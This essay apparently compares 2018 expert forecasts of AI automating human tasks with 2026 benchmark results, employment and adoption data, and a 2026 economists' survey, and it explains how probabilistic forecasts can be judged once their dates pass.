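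Tests that compare AI with professionals on paid digital work can't settle the 2018 forecasts, because their results differ so widely. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, far above the 60% that attendees forecast for 2028, but only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, far below the 21.5% they thought AI could already do in 2018.

Much of the difference comes from the size and type of the work. GDPval's tasks mostly produce text and office documents, which suit language models. A freelance project is longer, usually involves images or sound, and fails if any essential part is bad. If a project consists of ten independent, equally difficult tasks, and AI does each one well 83% of the time, it will complete about 16% of projects. At 69% per task, it will complete about 2.5%. Real tasks are neither independent nor equally difficult, but the example shows how AI could do most of the tasks in a project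 and still rarely complete a whole project. The survey's questions were about tasks, so a score for whole projects probably understates what AI can do by the survey's definition.

Both tests set a higher standard than "a typical human". GDPval compares AI with experienced professionals, and the freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index had each worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork, the marketplace the projects came from. AI work judged worse than theirs might still be as good as that of an average person in the same job.

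In other ways the tests are easier than the work they represent. The AI receives clear instructions and all the files it needs, and produces one result without having to ask the client anything. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean that workers delegate more and check more, not that AI could take over whole professions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has further exclusions, including physical labour, projects that require contact with the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as search-engine optimisation. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A score of 100% would therefore not show what AI can do in a large part of the economy.

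An average score also doesn't show which tasks AI can do reliably. A score of 85% could mean that AI always succeeds at 85% of the tasks, or that it succeeds at every task 85% of the time. An employer could hand over most of the work in the first case, but in the second someone would have to check all of it.

Checking is expensive because human experts have to open and compare the files. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, adjusting it until its scores for older models matched those of human graders. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human graders gave it 6.25%. One of GPT-5.5's designs included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude. A judge that can't use 3D software properly won't detect this. Measuring the share of all human tasks that AI can do would require an enormous number of human graders.

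Another approach is to measure how long a task AI can complete. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. These horizons have grown quickly, mainly on software tasks, but METR warned in May 2026 that its current set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

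A time horizon can't be converted into a share of all paid work, because the method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Center for AI Safety researchers found no such pattern on the Remote Labor Index. Models were no less successful on longer projects, and they still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

### From what AI can do to how people use it

The 2018 forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, so low adoption doesn't count against them. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of forecasts about work in the United States, reports that only 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026. The true figure may be higher, since people may overlook the AI built into other software.

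Employment data have the same limitation and are also hard to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite American research that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was not strongly linked to firms' adoption of generative AI, so something else may have caused at least part of it.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, reports that demand on the freelance marketplace was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from the impression that AI creates work for freelancers, and AI-related projects are not typical of the whole market. But the finding fits with the Remote Labor Index in one respect, since most projects still need a person.

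Employment can lag far behind technology even when machines clearly do the job. One Metaculus forecaster points out that the number of workers who processed photographs fell by half only between 2010 and 2015, when digital cameras had already made most of that work unnecessary. The median Metaculus forecast is that total American employment will rise by 1% by 2027, then be 0.5% lower by 2030 and 4% lower by 2035. A person could accept these figures and still expect AI to be able to do 60% of human tasks in 2028.

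### What economists and forecasters expected in 2026

In a study published in March 2026, Karger and colleagues separated AI capability from its economic effects more carefully than the 2018 survey did. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions), and the general public. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* puts the number of experts at nearly 200.

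Respondents first gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

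The researchers told respondents to ignore adoption and to count a capability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The 2018 survey had no such conditions. Economists on average gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress. This figure is not directly comparable with the attendees' even odds of AI doing half of all tasks by 2028, but both groups put the chance of major advances within a few years at about half or higher.

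Respondents expected much smaller economic effects than those advances might suggest. The median respondent in each group forecast annual growth of 2.5%, compared with about 2% in typical medium-term forecasts from governments and private firms. Even assuming the rapid scenario, experts expected growth of only around 4%. They expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

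The rapid scenario resembles the attendee survey's harder scenarios, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues described as "extreme labor displacement". Most experts in 2026 thought that more than half of adults would still be in the labour force 20 years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks. They may be underestimating the effect, since no economy has had such systems. Because the labour force includes people who are looking for work, a participation rate of 55% could include many unemployed people.

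Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected very capable AI to have different effects, and less because they expected it to arrive at different times. If that is right, the attendees' forecasts cover only the smaller part of what policy makers need to know. Those in Prague expected AI to do 90% of tasks in 15 years, and those in Stockholm in about 30.

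### What the outcome in 2028 can show

A forecast that gives only a date, such as Goertzel's 8 December 2026 for human-level AI, is wrong if the date passes and human-level AI hasn't arrived. A single event can refute a probability only if that probability was 0% or 100%. For example, someone who gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do 90% of human tasks by mid-2028 also gave a 90% chance that it wouldn't, so the forecast isn't refuted if AI can't do them by then.

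A single outcome can still be evidence for one forecaster over another. Suppose one person gave a 10% chance that a milestone would be reached by a certain date, another gave 1%, and an observer initially trusts them equally. If the milestone isn't reached, the observer should favour the person who said 1% only slightly, by 52% to 48%, because both thought this outcome very likely. If it is reached, the observer should favour the person who said 10% by 91% to 9%.

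Testing 10% forecasts properly takes many of them. If a well-calibrated person gives ten independent events a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that none will happen. It takes 29 such events before the chance of seeing none falls below 5%.

The attendee survey gives 15 median dates for its five scenarios, but they are far from independent. A breakthrough that brought the 50% scenario forward would probably bring the others forward too, and slow progress would delay them all. By mid-2028, only three of the preprint's 15 dates will have passed: the 10% and 50% probability dates for narrow systems at 50%, and the 10% probability date for narrow systems at 90%.
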